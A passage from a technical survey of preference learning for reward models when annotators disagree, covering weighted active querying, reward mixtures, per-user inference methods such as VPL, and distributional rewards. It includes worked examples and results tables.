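A developer can correct for uneven questioning by dividing each answer's weight by the probability that the program would choose that pair. Answers about rarely chosen pairs then count for more, and the fit approaches what uniformly chosen pairs would give. *Chatbot Arena* weights its votes this way because it chooses pairs actively. The correction requires every pair to have some chance of selection, so the program has to ask some of its questions at random.

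Adding random questions without weighting the answers would not help much. If all the other questions compare A with B, more than 75% of questions have to be random before B ranks first. With weights, any random share eventually gives the right order, but when the share is small, a few heavily weighted answers dominate the estimate and make it very noisy. We can apply the variance formula of Sargent and colleagues to the example to calculate how many questions are needed to estimate the difference between A and B with equal precision.

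| Share of random questions | Share comparing A with B | Answers needed, relative to all-random questioning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One third | 1 |
| 30% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 15% | 90% | 2 |
| 3% | 98% | 9 |

On this measure, the weighted active method is worse throughout than asking at random. It may still have other advantages, such as asking fewer questions about responses that nobody would use.

Sargent and colleagues reduce the cost by adding predictions from a language-model judge and using the human answers to correct the judge's bias. In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that an imperfect judge cannot replace human answers entirely, because if the chance of asking humans about a pair shrinks to zero, its win rate can no longer be reliably estimated at the usual statistical rate.

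Their results concern rankings of a fixed set of chatbots, where the same pair comes up many times. Reward modelling data is harder to correct. DeltaUCB and the D-optimal rule take the highest-scoring candidates, so a pair that never scores well has zero probability of selection and cannot be reweighted by dividing by that probability. To make this correction possible, a developer would have to build randomness into these rules and record the selection probabilities from the start.

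Even perfect weights recover only the Borda count over the responses in the pool, so adding similar responses can change the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among the rule's known failings. In the example, if three near-copies of B are added, A beats B and each copy by 60 to 40, while B only ties with its copies. A's average rises to 58%, B's falls to 56%, and A comes first with uniform pairs. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than two in five of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would win without any copies.

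Random questions also help because they keep bringing in answers about contested pairs that the selection rule would skip. If the records link each annotator's answers, a model with several reward functions could use those answers to find the groups of annotators.

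## The case for a mixture of reward functions

A mixture model can separate preferences that a single reward averages together. For the 60 to 40 split over the shelves, it can store a reward difference of +2.2 with a 60% share and one of −2.2 with a 40% share, instead of a single advantage of 0.32 for the middle shelf. The two differences give a reason to let each household choose its shelf, which the single figure does not. A mixture can also fit pooled answers that no single linear reward fits, such as the 50%, 90% and 74% in the earlier comparisons of shelves and speeds.

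Myers and colleagues, who devised the banana task, combine a mixture of reward functions with active querying. They ask people to rank several movements at a time instead of comparing two. Their program picks the set of movements whose ranking should give the most information about the reward functions and each one's share of the mixture.

### Learning several rewards from rankings

The program shows a person K movements, and the person ranks them from best to worst. The program has no record of who answered. In the model, each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, each a weighted sum of the same features, R_m(ξ) = ω_m·Φ(ξ). Reward function m accounts for a share α_m of the rankings, and the shares add up to one.

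For any one reward function, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person first picks a favourite from all K movements, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each movement's reward. They then pick a favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on until none are left. With only two movements, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The mixture averages over the reward functions:

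P(ranking) = Σ_m α_m × Π_i [ e^R_m(ξ_i) / (e^R_m(ξ_i) + … + e^R_m(ξ_K)) ]

Here ξ_1 is the person's favourite movement and ξ_K the least liked.

The shelf example shows what a ranking adds. Suppose half of the users gain 2.2 in reward for every shelf higher the banana goes, and the other half lose 2.2. Someone in the first half puts the top shelf first with probability 0.89 and then the middle shelf above the bottom one with probability 0.90, so they give the order top, middle, bottom about 80% of the time. The second half gives the reverse order equally often, so the middle shelf comes second in about 80% of the pooled rankings. If users were indifferent, it would come second a third of the time.

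In both cases, answers split 50 to 50 on every pair of shelves. If the program considers the two explanations equally likely, it learns nothing about which is right from an unlinked pairwise answer, but gains 0.17 bits from one ranking. When the users really are divided, the program typically needs about seven rankings to assign that explanation a 95% probability. Rankings help because they link several comparisons known to come from the same person.

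The program starts from a prior and applies Bayes' rule. In the experiments, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and every division of the shares is equally likely. The joint posterior over all the weights and shares is proportional to this prior multiplied by the mixture probability of each ranking so far.

The model attaches a reward function to each ranking, not to each person. This suits a driver who is usually timid but sometimes in a hurry, and it works with anonymous rankings. But the model does not use information about which rankings came from the same person, even when it is available.

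Each additional reward function also adds ambiguity, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. Different weights can put all the movements seen so far in the same order and still rank a new one differently. If two groups of annotators supply 60% and 40% of the rankings, the smaller group has supplied only about six after 15 rankings. The program has to estimate as many weights from those six as a single-reward model would estimate from all 15, and the rankings aren't labeled by group.

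### Choosing what to rank

The selection rule is again expected information gain, but the unknowns are now all the weights and shares. A contested feature is therefore worth asking about while the groups' weights are uncertain. Once those weights are well estimated, asking about the feature is no longer useful, because the remaining uncertainty is mainly about which group will answer, and the formula's second term subtracts that uncertainty. The objective does not include identifying a particular user's group.

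Six movements can be ranked in 720 ways, so one answer can carry up to 9.5 bits, compared with one bit for a pair. The large number of possible answers also makes the formula expensive to compute exactly, so Myers and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. The program draws 100 sets of weights and shares from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. This proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The program runs 100 separate chains of 200 steps and keeps only the last state of each, since a single chain can stay near one peak.
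2. For a candidate group of six movements, it simulates one ranking from each of the 100 parameter sets.
3. It divides the probability of each simulated ranking under its own parameter set by the average probability under all 100. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the information gain. If all the parameter sets predict the same rankings, the ratio is 1 and the gain is zero.
4. It searches for a better group by simulated annealing, swapping one movement at a time. Early on, the search often accepts a swap that lowers the score, which helps it escape from poor regions, and it becomes stricter as it goes on. The program runs ten searches of 30 steps and asks about the best group it found.

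The larger collection has 1,000 movements, which can form about 1.4 quadrillion groups of six. The program evaluates roughly 300 of these groups before each question, so it can find a good question but probably not the best one.

Even with a perfect search, picking the best next question each time (greedy selection) may not produce the best sequence of questions. Some objectives have a property called adaptive submodularity, which roughly means that a question never becomes more valuable as other answers come in. For these objectives, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the value that the best possible strategy would. Information gain lacks this property when each question depends on earlier answers, and in contrived cases greedy selection can do far worse.

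Volume removal does have the property, but its fault with identical movements also affects rankings and mixtures. Its score is the average probability removed when the program multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer without rescaling. If six movements are identical, all 720 rankings are equally likely, so every answer removes 99.9% of the probability and the query scores high even though the answer provides no information about the reward.

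### Results in simulation

Myers and colleagues ran simulations with two collections of movements. One contained 1,000 flights from LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, each described by eight features such as path length and final distance from the landing pad. The other contained 351 recordings of a Fetch robot placing a banana on a shelf, which differed in the shelf used, the robot's speed and grip, and the banana's position on the shelf.

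The first experiment compared a model with one reward function to a model with two, using random questions so that the selection rule could not influence the result. Each of 100 simulated pairs of experts, with weights and shares drawn from the prior, answered 15 questions with six movements each. The two-reward model's error fell with more answers. The median error of the single-reward model stayed roughly constant, and its mean error rose erratically, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

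Part of this difference comes from the error measure, which sums the squared distances from the estimate to both experts' weights. With eight weights drawn from the prior, the best single estimate, halfway between the experts, would still have an average error of 8. The simulated experts also behaved exactly as the two-reward model assumes. The result shows that 15 rankings are enough for a correct mixture to start learning, but real annotators may not fit the mixture as well.

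The next simulations kept the two-reward model and compared ways of choosing questions, using 75 simulated pairs of experts. On LunarLander, information gain reduced the error in the weights significantly faster than random selection or volume removal, and volume removal did worse than random selection. On the Fetch recordings, the difference in squared error was not significant. The researchers suggest that there were too few recordings, or that nearly all the recorded movements had extreme values on some feature, which makes linear weights easy to learn from any question.

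They also measured how well each method predicted the answers to new random questions. Information gain did significantly better on both collections. On LunarLander, it needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection and 60% fewer than volume removal to predict equally well. On the Fetch recordings, it needed about 25% fewer than either. The improvement carried over to behaviour, at least in LunarLander. Pilots trained on reward functions learned from information-gain questions scored significantly higher on the experts' true rewards than pilots trained on those learned from random questions, although scores varied widely.

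This method needs the number of groups as an input, but a developer rarely knows it in advance. Myers and colleagues tested how much the choice of number matters on an artificial task with five reward functions and three features. With the correct number, selecting queries by information gain did much better than the other selection methods on both measures, even though the paper's identifiability bound guarantees only that rankings of six items can separate two reward functions.

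The task favoured active selection. Of its 1,110 movements, 1,000 were very similar, 100 differed somewhat and only ten differed strongly. A random question therefore had about a 5% chance of including at least one of those ten.

Myers and colleagues then gave the program the wrong number of reward functions. They tried one, three, five and seven. Predictions were best with five and seven, and only the model with one did significantly worse. A developer who is unsure of the number can therefore guess high. They also suggest fitting the model with several different numbers of reward functions to discover the real one.

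This last simulation is their closest test of whether a single-reward model selects worse questions when annotators are divided. The M = 1 version selected questions by information gain under a single reward, and it made worse predictions. But it also predicted with a single reward, so the result could come from poor questions, a poor model or both. Fitting a five-reward model to the answers the M = 1 version collected would separate the two causes.

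### Two studies with people

The researchers repeated the comparison between information gain and random questions with human participants. In the LunarLander study, 24 people ranked flights. Before each question, they read one of two instructions: to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The first instruction appeared with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the second otherwise. The program was not given the instruction, so the task was the hidden context. Both conflicting sets of answers came from the same person.

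The Fetch study involved actual differences of taste. Its 26 participants worked in 13 pairs, and one partner, chosen at random, answered each question, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In both studies, each participant or pair answered 15 questions selected by information gain, 15 random questions, and 10 more random questions for evaluation.

Information gain led to significantly faster learning in both studies. On LunarLander, it needed nine or ten questions to predict as well as random selection did after 15, or about 35% fewer. With the banana, it was ahead early, but the two methods had nearly converged by the fifteenth question, and it needed only about 10% fewer questions to match random selection. The 10% figure is probably the better guide for tasks like the banana one, where a few obvious features separate the movements and almost any question is informative. The paper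 does not report how many of the 13 pairs wanted different shelves.

Myers and colleagues also tested whether people's answers required two reward functions. Using only the answers to random questions, they compared the fitted two-reward model with a simple single-reward model, whose weights pointed towards the average features of the top-ranked movements. They scored each model by the log probability it assigned to each new ranking, so values closer to zero are better.

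| Study | Simple single reward | Two-reward mixture | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 | Below 0.000001 |
| Fetch | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

If these are natural logarithms, the simple single reward did worse on LunarLander than giving all 720 orders the same probability, which would score −6.58. It is therefore a weak baseline. It uses only the first-place choice in each ranking, and its weights have a fixed overall size, so it cannot represent indifference. A Plackett-Luce model with one fitted reward would have been a fairer test. On the banana task, where two people with possibly different tastes supplied the answers, the mixture's advantage over even this weak baseline was not statistically significant.

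The studies also show how much work ranking takes. Each LunarLander participant watched and ordered 40 sets of six clips, 240 clips in all. The web page played the six clips side by side and let people undo a choice or restart the clips together. Myers and colleagues note that people could build a ranking from several pairwise comparisons or by repeatedly picking a favourite, but the longer rankings needed for many groups might take too much time. They propose adding other feedback, such as demonstrations, to reduce the work. The reported savings are in the number of rankings, not annotator time, so the studies leave open whether ranking six clips yields more information per hour than answering pairwise questions.

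### Mixtures for language models

Researchers have since applied mixtures to the reward models used for chatbots. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a different team from the one that tested D-optimal selection, begin with a theorem about the error of a single Bradley-Terry model. Suppose there are K groups, each with a share of at least ρ for every prompt, and let p_k be the average probability with which group k picks the first response. Then any single reward function has an average prediction loss of at least

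2ρK × average over prompts of Var(p_1, …, p_K) + H

where H is the entropy of an answer when the group is known. However flexible the reward function is, the first term remains as long as these averages differ between groups.

For the evenly contested shelf question, K is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16. The first term is then 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. The actual extra loss is slightly larger, at 0.53 bits, which equals the information one answer gives about the user's group. The bound can be much weaker for a prompt with many response pairs, because it averages each group's choices before comparing the groups, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

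Shen and colleagues call this error irreducible, but they measure it against a predictor that knows which group is answering. A mixture without that knowledge also predicts 50% for the shelf question and has the same loss as the single reward. The theorem therefore measures the benefit of knowing the group. A mixture can gain that benefit only if something in the prompt or elsewhere indicates who is asking or what they want.

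MiCRo looks for these clues in two stages. The first stage trains several reward functions, or heads, on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. A small network called a router takes the prompt as input and assigns each head a weight for that prompt. The training data are ordinary pairwise choices, and an extra loss term keeps the router from giving all the weight to one head.

The second stage adds a description of what the user wants, such as a scientifically rigorous answer, and retrains only the router on 50 labelled comparisons for each quality. After each comparison, it multiplies a head's weight by

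(probability the head gave to the chosen response)^(1/τ)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the description. With τ = 1, the update would be Bayes' rule. The researchers use values of 0.001 and below, which makes the choice of head almost all or nothing. If one head gives the chosen response 60% and another 59%, a single update at τ = 0.001 favours the first by about 20 million to one.

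The groups in these experiments are standards of judgement rather than sets of people. Shen and colleagues took responses rated on several qualities, turned each rating into a pairwise choice and mixed the choices without labels. The heads separated clearly on RPR, one of the two datasets, which covers nine qualities. The table shows how often the single reward, two of the ten heads and the final routed model agreed with the correct choice.

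| Quality | Single reward | Head 7 | Head 10 | Routed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour | 33% | 23% | 95% | 81% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 34% | 96% | 86% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 88% | 28% | 75% |
| Humour | 88% | 96% | 29% | 91% |

The single reward function favoured storytelling and humour so strongly that it did worse than chance on rigour and accuracy. The mixture captured both sets of preferences and raised average prediction accuracy across all nine qualities from 66% to 82%. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, where the qualities conflict less, it raised prediction accuracy only from 76% to 78%.

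Some of the gain on RPR comes from the labelled descriptions, which the single-reward baseline did not have for training. The gain was large when the training data was a deliberate mix of conflicting standards. When both models were trained instead on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons, the single reward reached 80% on the RPR test and MiCRo reached 81%.

Much as in the five-group test, too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads mostly received low weights. With extra heads, the router also needed more labelled examples to learn when to use each one. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads that make nearly the same predictions.

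Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, return to rankings and apply a Plackett-Luce mixture to language models. Each group has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model. A response's reward depends on how much more probable the adapted model makes it than the original model does. Training alternates between estimating the probability that each group produced each ranking and retraining every group's adapter, with more weight on the rankings that probably came from that group.

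To reduce the labour of ranking, the researchers lengthen the rankings without asking annotators to rank more responses. They have the original model generate additional responses and assume that the annotator would have ranked all of them below the existing ones. When they checked this with reward models trained on each standard, over 81% of the added responses scored lower than the existing ones. But they make the same assumption for every group, so it could hide a group that prefers the generated responses.

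Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Persona. UltraFeedback ranks four responses by four standards, and they kept only cases where the standards produced different rankings. Persona contains pairwise choices, and they took 12 demographic profiles from it. The baselines included MiCRo and two other mixtures of Bradley-Terry models.

| Method | Correct group, UltraFeedback | Correct group, Persona | Correct order of pairs, UltraFeedback | Correct order of pairs, Persona |
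|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | – | 63% | 58% |
| Three Bradley-Terry mixtures | 27% | 18–20% | 58–61% | 50–53% |
| MoPLEx | 71% | 57% | 75% | 76% |

The Bradley-Terry mixtures identified the four UltraFeedback standards barely better than chance (25%), and they ranked responses less accurately than the best single model on both datasets. This supports the objection that dividing scarce answers among several reward functions can make each of them worse. The results are less favourable to MiCRo than those in its own paper, but the set-ups differ, since Li and colleagues used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

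The mixture accounts for much of MoPLEx's improvement. Replacing it with a single Plackett-Luce model lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback from 75% to 65.5%, while removing the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%. But the researchers set the number of groups to the true number of standards or profiles. The method cannot change that number during training, a limitation they leave to future work.

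A mixture can also give a bad preference its own reward function, where a single reward might have diluted it. Shen and colleagues warn that a head may learn harmful or malicious preferences, and recommend testing every head on safety datasets and switching off any that favour the rejected responses. Li and colleagues warn that the groups may reflect spurious links between preferences and demographic traits.

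MiCRo and MoPLEx learn from existing datasets rather than choosing which questions to ask, and MiCRo picks its labelled examples at random. Each also produces a single best estimate of its reward functions, while calculating information gain requires an estimate of how uncertain they are. An active version of either method would have to add an uncertainty estimate, perhaps by training several copies as ActiveUltraFeedback does. Zhou and Biyik maintain such an estimate for a neural network's parameters, but they designed their method for a single annotator and leave adapting it to several to future work.

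## The case for inferring each annotator's reward

A mixture model sorts answers into a fixed number of groups, but tastes may also vary by degrees. One user of the banana robot may insist on the middle shelf, another may slightly prefer it, and a third may care only about the arm's speed. A program can instead treat each person as a point in a continuous space of tastes and use a few of that person's answers to estimate where the point lies. Any distinct groups will show up as clusters of points.

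This approach also keeps contested questions informative. In the shelf example, after 100 pooled answers, a single-reward model had only 0.007 bits to gain from asking again. A program that learns each person's tastes separately starts over with each new user, so the shelf question is as useful for the 101st user as for the first.

### Variational Preference Learning

Much of the recent work builds on Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL gives each annotator a hidden vector z, whose entries have no preset meaning. The vector has 8 to 32 entries in the robot experiments and 512 or more in the language experiments. A neural network takes z and an output a and returns a reward, r(a, z). This reward replaces the shared r(a) in the Bradley-Terry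 model, which then applies to one person at a time.

A second network, the encoder, estimates z. It takes several comparisons the person has already answered and returns a mean and a variance for each number in z. The program doesn't need the person's name or demographic details, but it does need a record of which answers came from the same person.

Ideally, training would make the observed answers as probable as possible after averaging over every value of z. That average is too hard to compute, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a quantity that is easier to estimate:

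average over z from the encoder of log P(answers, given z) − β × KL(encoder's belief about z ‖ prior over z)

The first term is high when the encoder's z predicts the person's answers well. The second term uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to penalize moving away from the prior, a Gaussian describing someone who has not answered anything yet. This penalty discourages confident estimates about a person from weak evidence. With β = 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the answers.

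The learned rewards can have very different scales for different people, because comparisons don't fix a common scale. This is a problem when a developer trains one robot policy to serve everybody, with z as an input. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of an output with the average probability that the person would prefer it to other outputs in the data, which puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count for one person, so it discards some information about how strongly she prefers one output to another. That loss matters less here than in a pooled model, because the policy doesn't have to trade her preferences off against anyone else's.

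### Choosing questions for a new person

After training, the program picks a set of questions for new users. It looks for the set whose answers carry the most information about z, and it does so by trying out the possible answers:

1. It draws many candidate sets of two to eight questions from the existing data.
2. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers, from 4 combinations for two questions to 256 for eight.
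3. It calculates how much information the answers would provide about z, treating all the combinations as equally likely, and keeps the best set.

The program does this only once, so every new user gets the same questions, whatever they answer first. In simulated control tasks, the chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with about half as many queries. Poddar and colleagues give a larger reduction in their implementation notes, with about two chosen questions instead of about eight random ones.

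Treating all combinations as equally likely simplifies the calculation, but it can make a lopsided question look more informative than it is. Suppose 1% of users like fast movements, 99% like slow ones, and everyone answers consistently. The answer to "slow or fast?" then gives only 0.08 bits of information about which kind of user is answering. If the program treats both answers as equally likely, the question appears to give a full bit, as much as one that divides users evenly. The assumption causes little error for single questions that do divide people evenly, though it still ignores that a person's answers to similar questions tend to agree.

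The active step also depends on the dataset of past comparisons from which VPL learns its space of tastes. If a single-reward program collected that dataset and skipped the shelf questions, the encoder has little evidence that people differ about shelves, and the active step cannot make up for that.

### A single Gaussian for one person

The encoder's belief about z is a Gaussian, so it has a single peak. To see when this matters, suppose z is one number, the user's reward difference d between the middle and bottom shelves. As before, half of the users have d = +2.2 and half have d = −2.2. The table compares two beliefs about d. The first starts with half its probability on each value, and the second starts as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. We update both with Bayes' rule, and the second always keeps a single peak.

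| Answers from this user so far | Two groups: chance of middle shelf next | Two groups: expected gain | Single peak: chance of middle shelf next | Single peak: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.53 bits | 50% | 0.37 bits |
| Three for the middle shelf | 90% | 0.003 bits | 84% | 0.12 bits |
| One for each shelf | 50% | 0.53 bits | 50% | 0.20 bits |
| Two for each shelf | 50% | 0.53 bits | 50% | 0.13 bits |

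Before any answers, the Gaussian peaks at indifference, although no users are indifferent. It is still wide enough to make the shelf question worth asking. The danger is that the robot acts without asking, because its best guess then matches no user. After three consistent answers, the two beliefs make similar predictions, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Contradictory answers are more of a problem. About 18% of these users will choose each shelf once in their first two answers, because they answer against their preference one time in ten. Under the two-group belief, one of those answers must be a slip, so the next answer has the same expected gain as the first. Under the single-peaked belief, the user now seems closer to indifferent, and the expected gain from the next answer falls by nearly half. That would be reasonable if the population included indifferent people. Unlike the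 pooled model's mistake, this one corrects itself if the questions continue, because a user with a real preference will eventually choose one shelf far more often.

VPL is more flexible than this example because its reward network need not be linear in z. The network could assign +2.2 to every positive z and −2.2 to every negative one, and a Gaussian over z would then describe both groups correctly. But this works only if people's z values after training follow the prior. Poddar and colleagues removed the pull towards the prior in their UltraFeedback experiments by setting β to zero. Groups can then form separate clusters, and an ambiguous set of answers may place a user between them, where the reward network has had no training. The variance can also shrink unchecked, which makes it a poor guide to what the program still needs to ask.

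Answers can also be ambiguous because users with different preferences would give the same ones. In a simulated task where a robot tidied a kitchen, some users sorted objects by function and others by material. Questions on which both kinds agreed left the belief about z wide, so the robot needed more questions to work out which kind of user it was serving.

Some systems discard this width when they make predictions. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of VPL that sets the variance to zero during evaluation. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes another version whose variance is the same in every direction. Such a belief cannot show that a user's preference about speed is known but their preference about shelves is not.

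### Accuracy with simulated annotators

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL's language-model rewards on two kinds of data. In Pets, two types of simulated user rank descriptions of animals. Both types like birds most and rabbits least, but they disagree about whether dogs are better than cats. The "divergent" version keeps only the comparisons between dogs and cats. UltraFeedback-P has two or four types of simulated user, each of which always picks the chatbot response that GPT-4 scored higher on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often each reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted the user's choice. The distributional model is the one from Siththaranjan and colleagues.

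| Dataset | Single reward | Distributional reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, divergent | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53% | 53% | 61% |

With the larger Llama 2 model, VPL reached 76% accuracy on the two-type data, compared with 47% for the single reward. VPL also did better than the baselines when the researchers flipped a quarter of the users' earlier answers. When they flipped half, which removes all information about the user, it did about as well as the single reward. VPL lost no accuracy on data from only one type of user, where both models scored 77%.

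The benchmarks made the task easier than it would be in practice. For the two-type data, the researchers removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no preference. This left about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs, any of which could help to tell the two types apart. In Pets, the earlier answers given to the encoder were always about dogs and cats. The four-type data kept pairs on which some of the types agreed, and VPL's advantage there was only eight points. The earlier answers in UltraFeedback-P also came from a small fixed pool, much like a standard survey, with 100 pairs for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues call the lack of large, realistic datasets from people with diverse preferences a key limitation of their work.

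In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can stop using z. The reward network can often predict choices fairly well from the responses alone, and the penalty is smallest when the encoder returns the prior for every user. Training may therefore give every user the same z, which reduces VPL to a single-reward model. On UltraFeedback-P data with four user types, this happened with two Llama 3 models at every penalty weight they tried. VPL's accuracy was 57%, the same as a single-reward model's.

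On their two-type data, VPL usually kept using z, but both models still scored about 62%. A single reward cannot score above 50% when two equally common types of user disagree about every pair, so this version of the data seems to have contained more agreement or an uneven mix of users. Either would leave less for personalisation to add.

To remedy this, they invent an opposite for each annotator by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. They train the encoder to give the annotator and the opposite opposing means and equal variances, which it cannot do if it ignores the answers. They then pass the Gaussian through a series of learned transformations, called a flow, that can turn it into a distribution with several peaks. This raised accuracy to 62% on the four-type data and 63–64% on the two-type data. All the annotators were again simulated.

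### Placing new users in a learned space

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards, learned from data that record who gave each answer. A new user's answers then only have to determine the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so there is again exactly one best fit. The program asks about the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain given the current information about the weights. It needs 10 to 20 questions. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

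Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, ask users directly about qualities such as the level of detail they want. Their program first learns from complete profiles how these preferences correlate, then chooses each question based on the previous answers. After five questions, its responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit came from the learned correlations. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation. The framework can use a linear model or a set of user types. With user types, the belief about a user can remain divided among several types after ambiguous answers.

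Other methods avoid fitting a Gaussian. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) represents the user as a point among the items, assumes she prefers whichever item is closer to that point, and draws samples from the posterior instead of approximating it with a fixed shape. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a new user as a weighted mix of earlier users and adjusts the weights after each comparison.

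In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested an extension of VPL on 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. The encoder uses Kim and Kim's swapping method and outputs a Gaussian over 32 numbers. On contested questions, where roughly 30% or more of people took the minority side, knowing a respondent's other answers raised prediction accuracy from 59% to 71%. The respondents formed a smooth gradient along the two main directions in which answers varied, with no clusters. This favours representing people in a continuous space over sorting them into a set number of groups, at least for these questions, although a two-dimensional plot can hide clusters that separate in other directions.

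Their program picks the question expected to reveal the most about the person's answers to other questions, rather than about z itself, so it doesn't ask about parts of z that affect no prediction. It stops once the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one was. On average it asked 8 of 131 available questions and kept 94% of the improvement that all the answers would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, kept at most 42%. On a second survey, of opinions and beliefs about the world, the program asked a quarter of the questions and kept 63%.

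These are shares of a fairly small improvement. When Xu and colleagues used the full set of World Values Survey answers to steer a language model, its accuracy rose from 63% for a generic respondent to 65%. On the second survey, steering with a person's answers raised accuracy by 11 points where that person held the minority view and lowered it by 4 points where they agreed with the majority. The respondents were real people, but they were answering a survey, not comparing the outputs of a robot or chatbot.

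### Choosing whom to ask

In all these methods, the annotator is fixed and the program chooses the questions. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the program chooses the annotator, or "teacher", and the questions are random. Teachers differ in how consistently they answer and in what they charge. At each step, the program either acts on what it has learned so far or pays a teacher to compare two items. In one example, the program recommends conferences to a reader by learning which kinds of research paper are most relevant. Its teachers are three professors, of whom one answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is highly reliable.

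Their program plans several steps ahead, weighing the cost of another answer against the better decisions it might allow. It did better than methods that gathered answers only for a fixed period, and better still when it could choose which teacher to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) takes a simpler approach, choosing at each step the teacher whose next answer should be most informative.

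Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers share one utility function and leave differences in values aside as an open problem in social choice theory. Like other models that vary only consistency, their model can represent a minority only as careless, and it would have this weakness if applied to the two groups of shelf users.

A program that inferred each person's tastes could choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Suppose its model includes the two groups, and it can put the shelf question either to a new user or to one who has already chosen the middle shelf once. The new user's answer would provide 0.53 bits of information about her group, while another answer from the second user would provide only 0.21 bits about hers. But if the robot is going to work in the second user's kitchen, the program should ask her, because her group is the one that matters there.

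## The case for a distribution of rewards without annotator identities

Inferring each annotator's reward requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Many datasets lack this information because their developers pooled the answers and dropped the names. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that a reward model can still flag outputs that annotators disagree about. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each output a distribution of rewards instead of one number. It uses ordinary anonymous comparisons, and the developer does not have to guess how many groups of annotators there are. Only the last layer of the network and the training objective change.

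### From two distributions to one answer

In the mean-and-variance form, the network returns a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for each output, which define a Gaussian. To predict a comparison, the model draws one reward for a and one for b, independently, and picks the output with the higher draw. The difference between two independent Gaussians is also a Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs, so

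P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, annotators should prefer a 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the figure falls to 64%.

The categorical form replaces the Gaussian with a distribution over ten evenly spaced reward values between 0 and 1. The network assigns a probability to each value, so the distribution can have several peaks. The chance that a wins is the total probability of the combinations in which its value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

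Unlike a reward posterior, this spread describes variation caused by hidden context, so it can stay wide however many answers the program collects.

We can't infer the spread from an even split on one pair, because the formula gives 50% for any σ when the means are equal. Contested and indifferent pairs therefore look the same here too, and can be told apart only by comparisons with other outputs. Suppose half of the banana robot's users give the bottom shelf a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2. Everyone agrees on the rewards of four other places, the program already knows those rewards, and nobody answers carelessly. The table compares how often the bottom shelf wins in this case and in one where every user gives it a reward of 0.

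| Reward of the other place | Users divided (2 or −2) | Users agree on 0 | Best-fitting Gaussian for divided users |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If the program asks about all four places equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian for the divided users has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.85. The wide spread correctly reflects the disagreement. But the Gaussian peaks at 0, a reward no user gives, and it would fit a population whose tastes vary gradually around 0 even better. The categorical form could put half its probability on a high value and half on a low one, which would at least show that there are two sides.

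Drawing the two rewards independently causes another problem. Suppose half of the users give outputs A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and the other half give them −1 and −2. Everybody prefers A, but a model with the right distribution for each output would sometimes compare one group's reward for A with the other group's reward for B, and so predict that A wins only 75% of the time. To match the unanimous answers, training has to distort the distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true distribution.

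### Helpfulness, harmlessness and jailbreaks

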